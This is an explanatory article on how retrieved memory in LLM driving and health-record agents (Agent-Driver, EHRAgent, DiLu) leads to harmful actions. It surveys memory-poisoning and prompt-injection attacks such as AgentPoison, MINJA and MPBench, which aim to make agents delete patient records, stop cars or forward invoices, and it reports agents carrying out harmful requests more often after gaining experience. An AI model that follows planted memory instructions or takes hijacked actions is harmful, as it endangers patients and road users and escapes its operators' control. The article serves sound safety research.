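# Harmful actions caused by retrieved memory in LLM driving and health-record agents

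## How driving and health-record agents use memory

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and on its own it produces only text. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a function that reports the position of the vehicle ahead or an interpreter that runs a database query. Researchers have built such agents to plan a car's path through traffic and to answer clinicians' questions from electronic health records, the digital medical histories that hospitals keep on patients.

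Many of these agents have a long-term memory, a store of records from earlier cases. A record usually pairs a past situation or question with the reasoning and action that followed. When a new case arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and adds them to the model's prompt (its input text) as demonstrations, or examples to follow. This is useful because adding a record lets the agent draw on new experience without anyone retraining the model. For the same reason, a wrong or altered record can change what the agent does without any change to the model. A driving agent may then stop without cause, and a health-record agent may issue a delete command or return another patient's data.

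### From a stored record to an action

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who study attacks on such agents in *AgentPoison*, write the choice of an action in one line:

a = LLM(q, E_K(q, D))

The query q is the current case, such as a description of the traffic or a clinician's question. The memory D is a set of pairs (k₁, v₁), (k₂, v₂) and so on, where each key k is a past query and each value v is its solution. E_K(q, D) is the set of K pairs whose keys are closest to q, where K is a small number set by the designer. The model receives the query and those pairs and outputs the action a, which the agent executes by calling a tool.

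Finding the closest keys requires a way to measure closeness. In the general form, an encoder (a separate neural network) turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. Chen and colleagues write this encoder as E_q and compare a query with a key by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, k) = E_q(q) · E_q(k) / (‖E_q(q)‖ ‖E_q(k)‖)

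The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the query has the embedding (3, 4), a key at (6, 8) scores 1, a key at (4, 3) scores 0.96 and a key at (4, −3) scores 0. With K = 2, the agent retrieves the first two. (The definition in *AgentPoison* actually asks for the keys with the minimum score, evidently a slip, since the same sentence describes them as the most relevant.)

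The formula compares the query only with the keys. The values, which contain the past actions, are retrieved with their keys but don't affect the score. Two records with the same description therefore score the same, even if one contains a good action and the other a bad one. Any protection against bad records has to come either before a record enters the store or after the model has made its choice.

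### One scene through Agent-Driver

*A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduced Agent-Driver, a research system from the University of Southern California, Stanford University and NVIDIA that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One of the paper's examples shows a car moving forward along a street with several pedestrians ahead.

The agent first processes sensor data with four neural modules: one detects objects, one predicts their movement, one estimates which patches of ground will be occupied at a given moment, and one maps lanes and road shoulders. More than 20 functions turn their output into short text messages. For each module, the LLM decides whether it needs the information and, if so, which functions to call, which keeps irrelevant detections out of the prompt. In the pedestrian scene, the functions return, among other things, the positions of two people,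 one about 14 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left and the other about 19 metres ahead. They also return predicted paths for the next three seconds and the distances to the road shoulders, 0.5 metres on the left and 4.5 metres on the right.

Agent-Driver uses this description to query its memory. Its commonsense memory contains written rules, such as keeping a safe distance from objects in front, and its experience memory contains past scenes, each with the trajectory that the car followed. Mao and colleagues filled the experience memory from the training portion of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenarios. They report that 0.1 percent of the training data is 23 samples, so the full experience memory has about 23,000 records. New demonstrations by human drivers can be added while the system is in use.

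The search has two stages. For the first, the agent forms a key for each past scene from the car's own state, its goal and its recent path, and scores all the records at once:

S = Q Λ Kᵀ

Q is the same set of numbers for the present scene, K here is the table of all stored keys, and Λ holds weights that set how much the car's state, goal and path each count. This weighted product leaves out the cosine formula's division by length but serves the same purpose. This first score does not include other road users, so a record can reach the shortlist because the car was moving in a similar way, whatever was in front of it. The second stage is meant to make up for such limits by having the LLM read the text descriptions of the shortlisted scenes and pick the one it judges most similar.

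For the pedestrian scene, the chosen record has a similarity score of 0.77 and a trajectory that ends about 12.3 metres ahead of the car. That trajectory goes into the prompt as a reference, along with the rules and the description of the street. The LLM first identifies one pedestrian, 18.8 metres ahead and about to cross from right to left, and notes a possible collision at the car's current speed. It then selects a general plan, to move forward while decelerating, from 31 possible combinations of manoeuvre and speed. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which Mao and colleagues had trained further on human driving, writes six waypoints covering three seconds. The first is 2.47 metres ahead and the last 13.22 metres ahead, so the car would slow from roughly 18 to 14 kilometres per hour.

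The retrieved trajectory began at 2.49 metres, almost the same point as the plan, which then ran about a metre further. In another worked scene, a left turn, the best match scored only 0.45 and the plan departed from it much more. The record ended 5.1 metres to the left and 8.3 metres ahead, while the plan ended 3.0 metres to the left and 6.3 metres ahead. Two scenes are limited evidence, but they show that a retrieved demonstration can strongly influence a plan without determining it.

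Before outputting a plan, the agent checks it for collisions. It places the car at each waypoint on its estimated map of occupied ground and looks for obstacles within a safety margin. If it finds one, an optimiser moves the waypoints, balancing closeness to the original plan against distance from obstacles. In the pedestrian scene, the agent finds none and leaves the trajectory unchanged. Because the check looks only for collisions, it would not alter a plan to brake hard on an empty road.

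Mao and colleagues removed the components one at a time, with the collision check off and a tenth of the training data. Removing the experience memory raised the average collision rate from 0.35 to 0.42 percent, more than any other removal did, but the difference amounts to only about four of the 6,019 validation scenes. Turning on the collision check had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 0.35 to 0.23 percent. Additional training on human trajectories also brought the plans much closer to the human driver's path, to an average distance of 0.74 metres, compared with 1.90 metres when the planner had only examples in its prompt.

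Most of these figures come from open-loop tests, in which the agent plans on recorded scenes and its plan does not change what happens next. In a closed-loop test in the CARLA driving simulator, where the vehicle carries out the plan and the surroundings respond, Agent-Driver completed 91 percent of its route distance, more than any other system compared, but its driving score, which also penalises collisions and traffic violations, was 57.3, against 64.3 for the best competitor.

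### One clinical question through EHRAgent

In hospital data, the answer to a simple question may be scattered across several large tables, and clinicians often depend on data engineers to extract it. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *EHRAgent*, which takes a question in ordinary language and writes a program to answer it. They tested it with GPT-4 on questions about MIMIC-III and eICU, two research databases of critical-care patients, and on a third question set, TREQS. MIMIC-III alone has 26 tables on some 46,000 patients.

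Suppose a clinician asks EHRAgent how often a particular patient received aspirin. The agent first gives the model a description of the tables and their columns, and the model notes where the relevant information is, in this case the drug-name column of the prescriptions table. The agent also keeps a memory of past questions and the code that solved them. It then retrieves the four most similar cases from this memory to replace the fixed examples it started with.

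EHRAgent measures similarity by Levenshtein or edit distance, which is simpler than an embedding. This is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, negated so that the smallest distance gives the highest score. Edit distance compares spelling, not meaning, so "Did patient 1042 receive aspirin?" is one character away from the same question about patient 1043 but far from a reworded question about patient 1042. This is sensible for finding reusable code, since the program for one patient often works for another once the identifier changes. However, the examples in the prompt may well concern another patient's records.

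The model now receives the table descriptions, the definitions of the available tools, the four demonstrations, the question and its own note, and writes a Python program. An executor runs the program and returns the result. If the program fails, the agent collects the type, message and location of the error and asks an LLM for the most probable cause. The model then uses this explanation to revise the program. The process ends when the model marks the task as complete or after ten steps.

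The agent's tools affect what a bad demonstration could cause. Shi and colleagues describe them as aids to calculation and information retrieval, and note that users can add a tool by defining it in ordinary language. Answering the test questions correctly requires only reading records. Whether the agent could also change or erase a patient's record in a given installation depends on the functions its operator has supplied and the database permissions of the account that runs the code. This matters because Chen and colleagues chose the deletion of patient information as the action to provoke when they attacked EHRAgent.

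On MIMIC-III, EHRAgent answered 59.0 percent of the questions correctly, nearly 20 percentage points more than the best of the nine alternatives. Without long-term memory, it answered 51.7 percent correctly. Removing any of the other three main components reduced accuracy more than removing memory did. Without the cycle of running and revising code, accuracy fell to 24.6 percent.

EHRAgent produced a program that ran for 85.9 percent of the MIMIC-III questions, but about 27 in every 100 questions ended with working code and a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues warn that in clinical settings, admitting failure is generally preferable to giving an incorrect answer. These wrong answers could also affect the memory, which is supposed to contain only successful cases. An agent that treated every error-free run as a success would store many mistakes and later retrieve them as examples, even without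 an attacker.

### DiLu and the driving systems that followed

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest memory-based driving agents, already had the problem of an agent that writes its own records. Inspired by how people learn to drive with relatively little practice, it gives an LLM a small memory that grows with experience. Each record's key is a written description of the traffic scene, which the agent turns into an embedding for search, and its value is the reasoning that led to the right decision. People created the first five records.

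After each simulated drive, a reflection module adds records to the memory store. If the drive ended safely, the module saves a few key moments. If it ended in a collision, an LLM receives the scene and the original reasoning, identifies the error, corrects the reasoning and proposes a way to avoid similar errors. The module then saves the corrected reasoning.

Memory helped the agent drive much longer without a collision in a motorway simulator. With no demonstrations in the prompt, the median drive lasted fewer than 5 of the 30 decision steps before a collision. With 40 records in the store, the median exceeded 25 steps in every setting that included demonstrations. Wen and colleagues compare this with conventional reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which needed 600,000 practice drives for a similar result. The test was small, with ten runs per setting, and the simulator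 is much simpler than a city street. The results still show why designers want such a memory and how heavily an agent can depend on a few dozen records.

Later systems kept the principle but changed what the records contain and how the search works. *MTRDrive* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, searches by image. An encoder turns the front camera's view into an embedding, and the system uses cosine similarity to find the past scenes that look most like it. Each record contains a description of the scene, the agent's reasoning, the tools it used, its decision and some background data. The retrieved records influence which tool the agent calls and how it drives. In one roadwork scene, for example, the agent retrieves a past case with orange cones and a digital sign, runs an object detector as that case suggests, and decides to slow down and bear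 left. Luo and colleagues also trained the model to ignore retrieved records that do not apply, with a reward of 1.0 for correctly using records and 0.5 for correctly ignoring them. On roadwork scenes absent from its training, MTRDrive made the right planning decision in 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 29.7 percent for a general-purpose model more than twenty times its size.

Chen, Jia and Zhong (2026), in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, focus more on how records enter memory. Their agent retrieves the four best entries but cannot write to long-term memory while it is reasoning. New experience is added later, offline, and only after a verifier confirms that the final answer was correct, the tool calls were valid and the reasoning agreed with the tools' output. Consolidating experience this way raised accuracy on multiple-choice driving questions by 3.57 percentage points without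 changing the model. Each entry also has a utility weight, which rises when the verifier judges that the entry helped. A higher weight makes an entry more likely to be retrieved, so the system would equally promote a bad record that the verifier had missed. Chen, Jia and Zhong tested the system on questions about driving scenes and did not let it control a vehicle.

Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) go furthest in verifying memories. In *XMind*, they argue that a correction written by an LLM after a crash, as in DiLu, is a guess until somebody tests it. Their agent returns to a critical moment of a simulated drive and replays it with each available action: changing lanes to either side, speeding up, slowing down or carrying on. It tests each action for four seconds under four traffic conditions, with two ways of continuing the drive. An action counts as recoverable if at least one continuation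 avoids a collision under every condition, and as dangerous if both continuations end in a collision under at least two of the four. The rest count as uncertain. The record keeps the outcomes for all the actions, whereas earlier memories mostly kept only the outcome of the action the agent took.

Guo and colleagues also limit when a record can influence the agent. The agent first chooses an action from recent traffic alone. It consults long-term memory only if a nearby vehicle poses enough risk, and accepts only records with the same type of scene and the main threat in the same direction. If the action recommended in the best record matches the agent's choice, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the model decides again with the record in its prompt.

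With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model, XMind finished between 83.3 and 93.3 percent of its simulated drives without a collision, depending on the traffic. DiLu finished between 46.7 and 73.3 percent with the same model. In a separate test in dense traffic, the success rate was 50.0 percent with no memory, 66.7 percent with only recent traffic frames, and 83.3 percent with retrieved records as well. The rate dropped to 78.9 percent when an LLM's untested reflections supplied the recommended actions. In this simulator, memory therefore still improves the driving of a model far more capable than those of 2023.

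In one case from Guo and colleagues, a single record reverses the agent's decision. A vehicle close ahead poses a high risk, and the agent first chooses to slow down. It then retrieves a record of a similar threat in which a lane change to the right avoided a collision under all four conditions and every other action failed, so it moves to the right instead. Guo and colleagues present this as the mechanism working as intended, and on two sets of recorded real traffic the memory did lower the estimated risk. On a third, smaller set with 38 dangerous events, the retrieved records prompted two lane changes and one switch from slowing down to carrying on, and the average peak risk was slightly higher than without them. The difference is small and rests on those three decisions. Nobody had tampered with the records, and each had passed a verification procedure in simulation, but they did not fit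 the new situation well enough.

Some driving agents use memory of the current drive rather than of past cases. In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model notes on roughly the last ten seconds of the same drive. By their count, 0.4 seconds of video from four cameras takes 3,200 tokens (the units of text or image data that a model handles), and four seconds takes about 32,000. A written note that a certain car reached the crossing first takes far fewer, and it helps the agent to take its turn at an all-way stop. Such notes can be wrong, but they come from the current drive and soon drop out of use, so a poisoned record from an earlier case cannot reach the agent through them.

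### Research prototypes and deployed systems

All of these systems are research prototypes. Agent-Driver ran on recorded driving scenes and in a simulator, and EHRAgent ran on research databases of health records. Chen and colleagues call both "real-world" agents, which is a fair description of their data but not of how they were run. Mao and colleagues left real-time operation to future work. Luo and colleagues describe a substantial gap between the current abilities of vision-language models and the reliability needed on real roads.

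Yan and colleagues note that self-driving cars are in commercial service, and describe models that turn images and language directly into driving actions as one of the prevailing approaches in the field. Neither statement shows that a car on sale or in a taxi fleet retrieves past cases before it acts. NVIDIA employees took part in Yan and colleagues' research and Xiaomi employees took part in MTRDrive, but their involvement does not show what either company's products contain.

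There is even less evidence about use in hospitals. Shi and colleagues report no installation in a working hospital. The data agreement for MIMIC-III and eICU barred them from passing confidential patient data to third parties, including through online model services, and they list privacy, safety and ethics as issues to address in moving toward clinical use.

The risk arises only where a model's output leads to an action and past cases enter its prompt. A voice assistant in a car or a program that drafts notes for a doctor may contain an LLM and still leave every action to a person. The papers on these agents do not report whether any production vehicle or hospital record system meets either condition, so they cannot be used to estimate how many systems now in use could fail in this way.

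## Why a retrieved record changes what the agent does

Models often act on a retrieved record, even though it is only extra text in the prompt and nothing in the program obliges them to. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a retrieved query resembles the present one, the more closely the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. The paper calls this the experience-following property. Because of it, an agent can repeat both its successes and its mistakes in new tasks. Attackers who deliberately poison an agent's memory exploit the same tendency.

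### How closely agents follow their records

Xiong and colleagues ran three agents through long sequences of tasks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent answered 2,392 questions about MIMIC-III, starting with 100 records and retrieving four per question. Agent-Driver planned 2,000 nuScenes scenes, starting with 180 records and retrieving one per scene. The third agent identified attacks on networks of internet-connected devices in 1,200 cases, with three records for each. The researchers simplified Agent-Driver's search to take the single nearest record, removing the step in which the LLM chooses among the retrieved records, and had EHRAgent search by embedding instead of edit distance.

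For every task, the researchers measured the similarity between the retrieved query and the current one (input similarity) and between their outputs (output similarity). For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with a code plagiarism detector, which compared the new program with the retrieved one. As the memory filled up and closer matches became available, both similarities rose together in all three agents. Agent-Driver showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

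This is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. The main graphs plot running averages, and two quantities that both rise as the memory grows will appear related even if neither affects the other. For Agent-Driver there is a further problem. The appendix gives the measure as

output similarity = exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²)

where v₁ is the planned trajectory and v₂ is the correct trajectory for the present scene, not the retrieved one. The score is 1 for identical trajectories and 0.37 for a distance of 1. On that definition, the driving graph shows that plans become more accurate as the retrieved scenes get closer, which could happen without any copying.

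A better test is to change a record and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Xiong and colleagues did this with Agent-Driver by keeping the retrieved scenes but replacing the agent's own stored trajectories with the correct ones, and the success rates of the two versions differed immediately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the memories of four agent systems across nine sets of tasks. When they removed past cases, emptied them of content or substituted cases from unrelated tasks, performance dropped substantially on most tasks. Short lessons distilled from past cases had much less influence, and replacing them with meaningless characters often made almost no difference. Agent-Driver and EHRAgent both store concrete past cases, the kind of memory that had the stronger effect.

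In an extreme example from robotics, *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) reports that replacing a robot-control model's demonstrations with ones from a different task cut its success rate from 87.9 to 1.7 percent on one group of 12 tasks.

Earlier research on language models helps explain why a record's similarity to the current case matters. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered performance only marginally. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to learn the format and the range of possible answers. *Z-ICL* (2022), however, describes a "copying effect" in which the model tends to repeat an example's label when that example is very similar to the test question. The two findings are compatible if copying grows with similarity. If so, a memory that searches for the nearest past case retrieves the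 one the model is most likely to copy. Training may strengthen this tendency, since *Contrast Matters* (2026) found more blind copying in models trained on closely similar examples than in models trained on contrasting ones.

### Which records the agent keeps

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records to memory. The first keeps the initial memory fixed, and the second stores every completed task. The third, a coarse rule, stores a task if an LLM approves the result. For EHRAgent, this approval was the model's own signal that it had finished. The fourth, a strict rule, compares the result with the correct answer to simulate a careful human reviewer.

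They combined the selective rules with three ways of deleting records. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved of late, such as those EHRAgent had not used in 200 tasks. History-based deletion removes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times with poor results on average:

(1/n) × [Φ(task 1) + … + Φ(task n)] ≤ β

Here n is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, Φ scores the result each time, and β is the minimum acceptable average. The third method combines the other two. Xiong and colleagues write it as a product, which would delete only records that fail both tests. But it left fewer records than either method alone, so it evidently deletes records that fail either test.

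| Rule | EHRAgent: correct answers (records kept) | Agent-Driver: successful plans (records kept) | Network agent: correct answers (records kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Coarse selection | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
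| Strict, periodic deletion | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict, history-based deletion | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict, combined deletion | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was negligible for the network agent. The quality of the records mattered more than their number. Coarse and strict selection both left Agent-Driver with nearly 1,200 records, but its success rate was 37.0 percent with coarse selection and 50.9 percent with strict selection. The LLM judge for driving had approved plans that generally moved towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, but many of those plans were evidently poor examples.

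Using a poor judge to choose which records to delete can also make an agent perform worse. With the coarse judge, history-based deletion lowered Agent-Driver's success rate from 37.0 to 34.0 percent and the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, apparently because the judge sometimes removed useful records.

The strict results show what good selection could achieve, but they would be hard to match in an installed system because a hospital using the agent would not already have the correct answer to every question. For driving, a plan counts as successful if it stays within an average of 2.5 metres of the recorded path, which measures accuracy and only indirectly safety.

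### Errors that spread through memory

Error propagation begins when the agent retrieves a faulty record and repeats its error. If the agent stores the new result, it can retrieve the error from two records instead of one in later tasks. The performance gap between Agent-Driver and a version with corrected trajectories widened over time when Agent-Driver stored everything or used the coarse judge. With strict selection, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks Agent-Driver slightly outperformed the corrected version.

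Xiong and colleagues also added random noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, to the trajectories in Agent-Driver's initial memory and kept that memory fixed. Performance fell rapidly within 500 executions, though they give no figure for the drop. If the noise applied to each coordinate separately, in metres, it moved a waypoint by about 2.8 metres on average, so a typical altered record would have failed the 2.5-metre test. Because the agent stored nothing new in this experiment, the drop demonstrates only the first step of propagation, from a bad record to a bad plan. The evidence for the second step is the widening gap in the other experiment.

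Deleting the original record may not stop an error from recurring. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a related process, error reproduction, in which an agent follows a faulty rule, logs what it did, and later derives a new rule from that log, so the error returns even if somebody has deleted the first rule. The paper proposes keeping the logs, writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding that guidance afterwards. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 43.8 percent of simulated science tasks with logs alone, 36.3 percent with logs and stored rules, and 52.6 percent with temporary guidance. Stored rules are not always harmful, however, since Gemma-4-31B did best with logs and stored rules.

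Errors can also appear in a memory built entirely from correct cases. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without memory. The model went through the solutions one puzzle at a time, repeatedly rewriting its lessons. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6 percent of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles. The repeated rewriting dropped useful details and introduced false rules.

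### Correct records that fit the present task badly

Some records are correct for their own task but still make poor demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues call reusing such records misaligned experience replay. They examined the records that history-based deletion had removed from EHRAgent. The questions in those records were about as similar to the new questions as those in the retained records, but the agent could not make good use of them, and the programs it wrote had much less in common with the stored ones.

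A record can also become a bad match because circumstances change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, uses the term "skill shadowing" for one version of this, in which the environment or goal changes but the agent repeats a procedure that worked before. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from a game whose horizontal control reverses between levels. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a program that searches a table staff stopped updating last month. It would still run without an error and report that a patient had received no aspirin, even if the patient had been given some since then.

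### Four roles that a record can play

A record can serve as evidence about the world, an example to imitate, an instruction or a permission. Two invented records show why the difference matters. In the driving record, a car reached a junction without traffic lights and continued safely without stopping because the crossing road was clear. In the patient record, a clinician asked whether patient 1042 had received aspirin, and a program searched the prescriptions table for that patient and answered yes.

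Each record is evidence only for a narrow claim about the past. The driving record shows that one car crossed one junction safely, which does not help the agent judge whether a lorry is approaching now. The patient record shows that the table listed aspirin for patient 1042 when the program ran. Staff may have corrected the entry since, and the record does not show what patient 1043 received. A record is better evidence if the agent can inspect what it was based on, which is why Guo and colleagues store the supporting simulations along with the outcomes.

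Both records work better as examples, which is how designers mainly intend them to be used. The driving record is useful at a junction with the same layout, visibility and priority rules. *LimSim++* (2024), which introduced a driving simulator for LLM agents, describes a similar case. The agent assumed that it had to halt at the stop line of a junction without lights when it had no memory, but correctly judged that it could continue when it did. The patient record is a good example of how to write the program, as long as the agent changes the patient's identifier.

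An agent that treats a record as an instruction is generalising from one success, which is not enough to support a rule. "Do not stop at junctions without lights" is wrong wherever there is a stop sign, and "look for drugs in the prescriptions table" misses a dose that staff recorded elsewhere. Some designs separate rules from cases. *AgentsCoDriver* (2024), for instance, divides a driving agent's memory into traffic rules, past scenes and lessons from mistakes. But lessons an LLM writes for itself do not have the authority of traffic law. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stored rule that a household task was complete once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The log behind the rule contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

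Neither record gives the agent permission to act. Whether a car may enter a junction depends on the law and the traffic at that moment. The clinician who asked about patient 1042 may have been treating that patient, but another user who asks about patient 1043 needs a separate right of access. A hospital's approval of one deletion does not authorise the next. EHRAgent's memory pairs questions with code, which may not identify who asked or what that person had the right to see.

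Experiments suggest that agents become readier to act when they have records of past success. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from harmless web tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the requests without the experience and 51 percent with it. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38 percent, so the increase came from the content of the experience rather than the added text. They attribute the increase to the records containing ways of completing tasks but no guidance on when to refuse.

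Retrieved text can make unsafe actions more likely when it closely matches the request. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models written procedures for harmless tasks. Accuracy on harmless requests rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action also rose. That share was 53.4 percent with procedures matched to the request, 43.4 percent with randomly chosen procedures and 39.1 percent with unrelated text. One agent refused to microwave a mobile phone without the procedures but did it once it had them. The requests in both studies were harmful, so the results do not show that an agent would delete a patient's record in response to an innocent question.

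### Can memory cause harm without an attacker?

An ordinary mistake in memory is enough to cause a harmful action if three conditions hold. A record's similarity to the current situation does not establish that the record is correct, the model imitates what it retrieves, and the agent carries out the resulting action without an independent check.

The premise about similarity is the most secure, because the retrieval score ignores the stored action. Similarity may still be a good guide when the memory is well kept. Agent-Driver achieved high success rates at high similarity when its records were strictly selected, but with unfiltered records its success stayed low even when the retrieved scenes were close matches. Asking an LLM to choose among the candidates does not necessarily help. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that coding agents did worse when an LLM picked the three most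 helpful memories from 20 candidates than when they used similarity alone.

Agents tend to imitate retrieved records, but often they don't. Lee and colleagues studied 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks that the same model had solved three times out of three without it. An LLM judge traced 184 of them (52 percent) to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases, outside its proper scope in 41 and misused in 45, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 failures. Agents' results also vary between attempts without memory. In a rerun without it, the agent failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had usually solved before.

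Memory can also change driving for reasons that have little to do with imitation. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on merging into simulated motorway traffic. A reconstruction of DiLu avoided collisions in 51 percent of tests without memory and 67 percent with records from one set of eight practice drives. The figure rose to 80 percent with irrelevant text of the same length, and to 98 percent with a single short instruction to be cautious. Some of the apparent learning from experience may therefore be a general shift towards caution.

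Agents differ in whether anything checks their actions. EHRAgent's debugging step responds only when code fails to run, so it does not catch a program that runs without errors on the wrong patient's data. A clinician may notice the mistake in the answer before relying on a lookup, but by then a deletion has already happened. Agent-Driver does check for collisions, but this does not prevent an unnecessary stop.

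The main objection to the argument is that good records improve performance and can outweigh bad ones. There is plenty of evidence that good records help. In *LimSim++*, memory raised the driving agent's success rate to 100 percent and its driving score by 37.8 percent. Lee and colleagues raised average performance across eight sets of tasks from 79.5 to 90.2 by letting the agent check each lesson against the log it came from. But *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that missing or poorly matched records can still make an agent worse at new tasks.

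The benefit of memory can also depend on which records the agent has. Jia and Li repeated their merging test with ten sets of practice drives. With only one set did the reconstruction of DiLu beat the agent without memory, and with five it did significantly worse. On average, memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 percentage points. In another test, the agent crashed in every hazardous drive with one set of records, and with a different set it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time in all of them. Nobody had tampered with the records that caused these failures. These results come from a small model in a simple simulator, and Guo and colleagues found a clear benefit with GPT-6 Astra and records verified in simulation.

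Retrieval can also improve an agent's average performance while causing rare, serious failures, and correct answers to other questions don't restore a deleted health record. Whether good records can outweigh a bad one within a single decision depends partly on how many the agent retrieves. EHRAgent puts four in its prompt, and in experiments described in a later section, correct records could outweigh poisoned ones in a health-record agent. Agent-Driver uses one past trajectory at a time, so if that trajectory is wrong, the prompt has no other past case to contradict it.

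## What counts as a hijacked action and how it is measured

Action hijacking means deliberately causing an agent to take a target action that its user did not ask for and the situation does not call for. If a bad record makes an agent stop a car or delete a health record without anyone intending it, the action is not hijacked. Nor is a sudden stop when a child has run into the road, or a deletion requested by an authorised member of staff.

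An observer cannot tell from the action alone whether an attacker was involved. A car that brakes on an empty road behaves the same whether the cause is a mislabelled record or one an attacker planted. An investigator would have to find out where the record came from. An experimenter can instead compare how often the agent takes the target action with and without the attack.

Hijacking through memory also differs from a prompt injection confined to one session. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email which falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without long-term memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the statement as a preference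 and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the prompt. Prompt injection can therefore put a poisoned record into memory, but the harm comes later, when the user makes an innocent request.

Poisoning training data changes the model itself, so the harmful behaviour carries over to every system that uses the model. A poisoned record leaves the model unchanged and affects only the agents that search the memory store that contains it. Deleting the record removes the cause, unless the agent has already copied the error into new records. The attacker also doesn't need to train a model, which Chen and colleagues list as an advantage of their method.

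### Who can write to an agent's memory

A database insider or a supplier has the most direct access to the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues assume such an attacker, who can add a few records to the memory but does not control the rest of the system. They suggest this could happen if an outside company hosts the memory, or if the agent draws on an unverified source, such as a Wikipedia page that anyone can edit.

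An ordinary user has no access to the database but may still influence it, because many agents save their completed tasks. An attack called MINJA, described in a later section, plants records using only ordinary queries. This attack matters most when several people share one memory, because one user's record can then reach another user.

Someone who writes an outside document needs even less access, because the agent only has to read the document during a task and save something from it. The agent itself can also write a harmful record, either by storing its own mistake or by passing something on to another agent. *MemPoison* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, includes messages from other agents as a route into memory, alongside user input and tool output.

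These attackers have different degrees of control. A supplier can choose the exact wording of a record's key and value. The author of a web page has to get the agent to save the planted text, cannot be sure how the agent will reword it, and does not know which other records the agent might retrieve instead.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies the outside-document route in detail. Its attacker cannot read or alter the memory, pose as the user or see the agent's reasoning. The study excludes attackers who act as users, as well as memories that several users share, so its results do not cover a hospital insider or a clinician who misuses a shared agent.

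They identify four write channels, which differ in what prompts the agent to write and what decides the content:

- **Explicit instruction.** Text in front of the agent tells it to save something, and the agent saves what the text specifies.
- **Standing policy.** The operator's permanent instructions tell the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When a session ends or the text grows too long, the agent condenses it into a summary for long-term memory. Planted text can survive in the summary.
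- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, along with any step that the attacker slipped into the task.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks. They ran it on OpenClaw and HERMES, two agent systems that handle tasks such as email, files and web browsing, using GPT-OSS-120B as the model in both. After each task, an LLM judge searched the agent's memory for the instruction that the attack had tried to plant, or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, a user then asked a related question, and the researchers checked whether the agent's response reflected the instruction. They calculated the rate for this second check only from cases in which the agent had stored the instruction.

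| What the attacker plants | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: then followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: then followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
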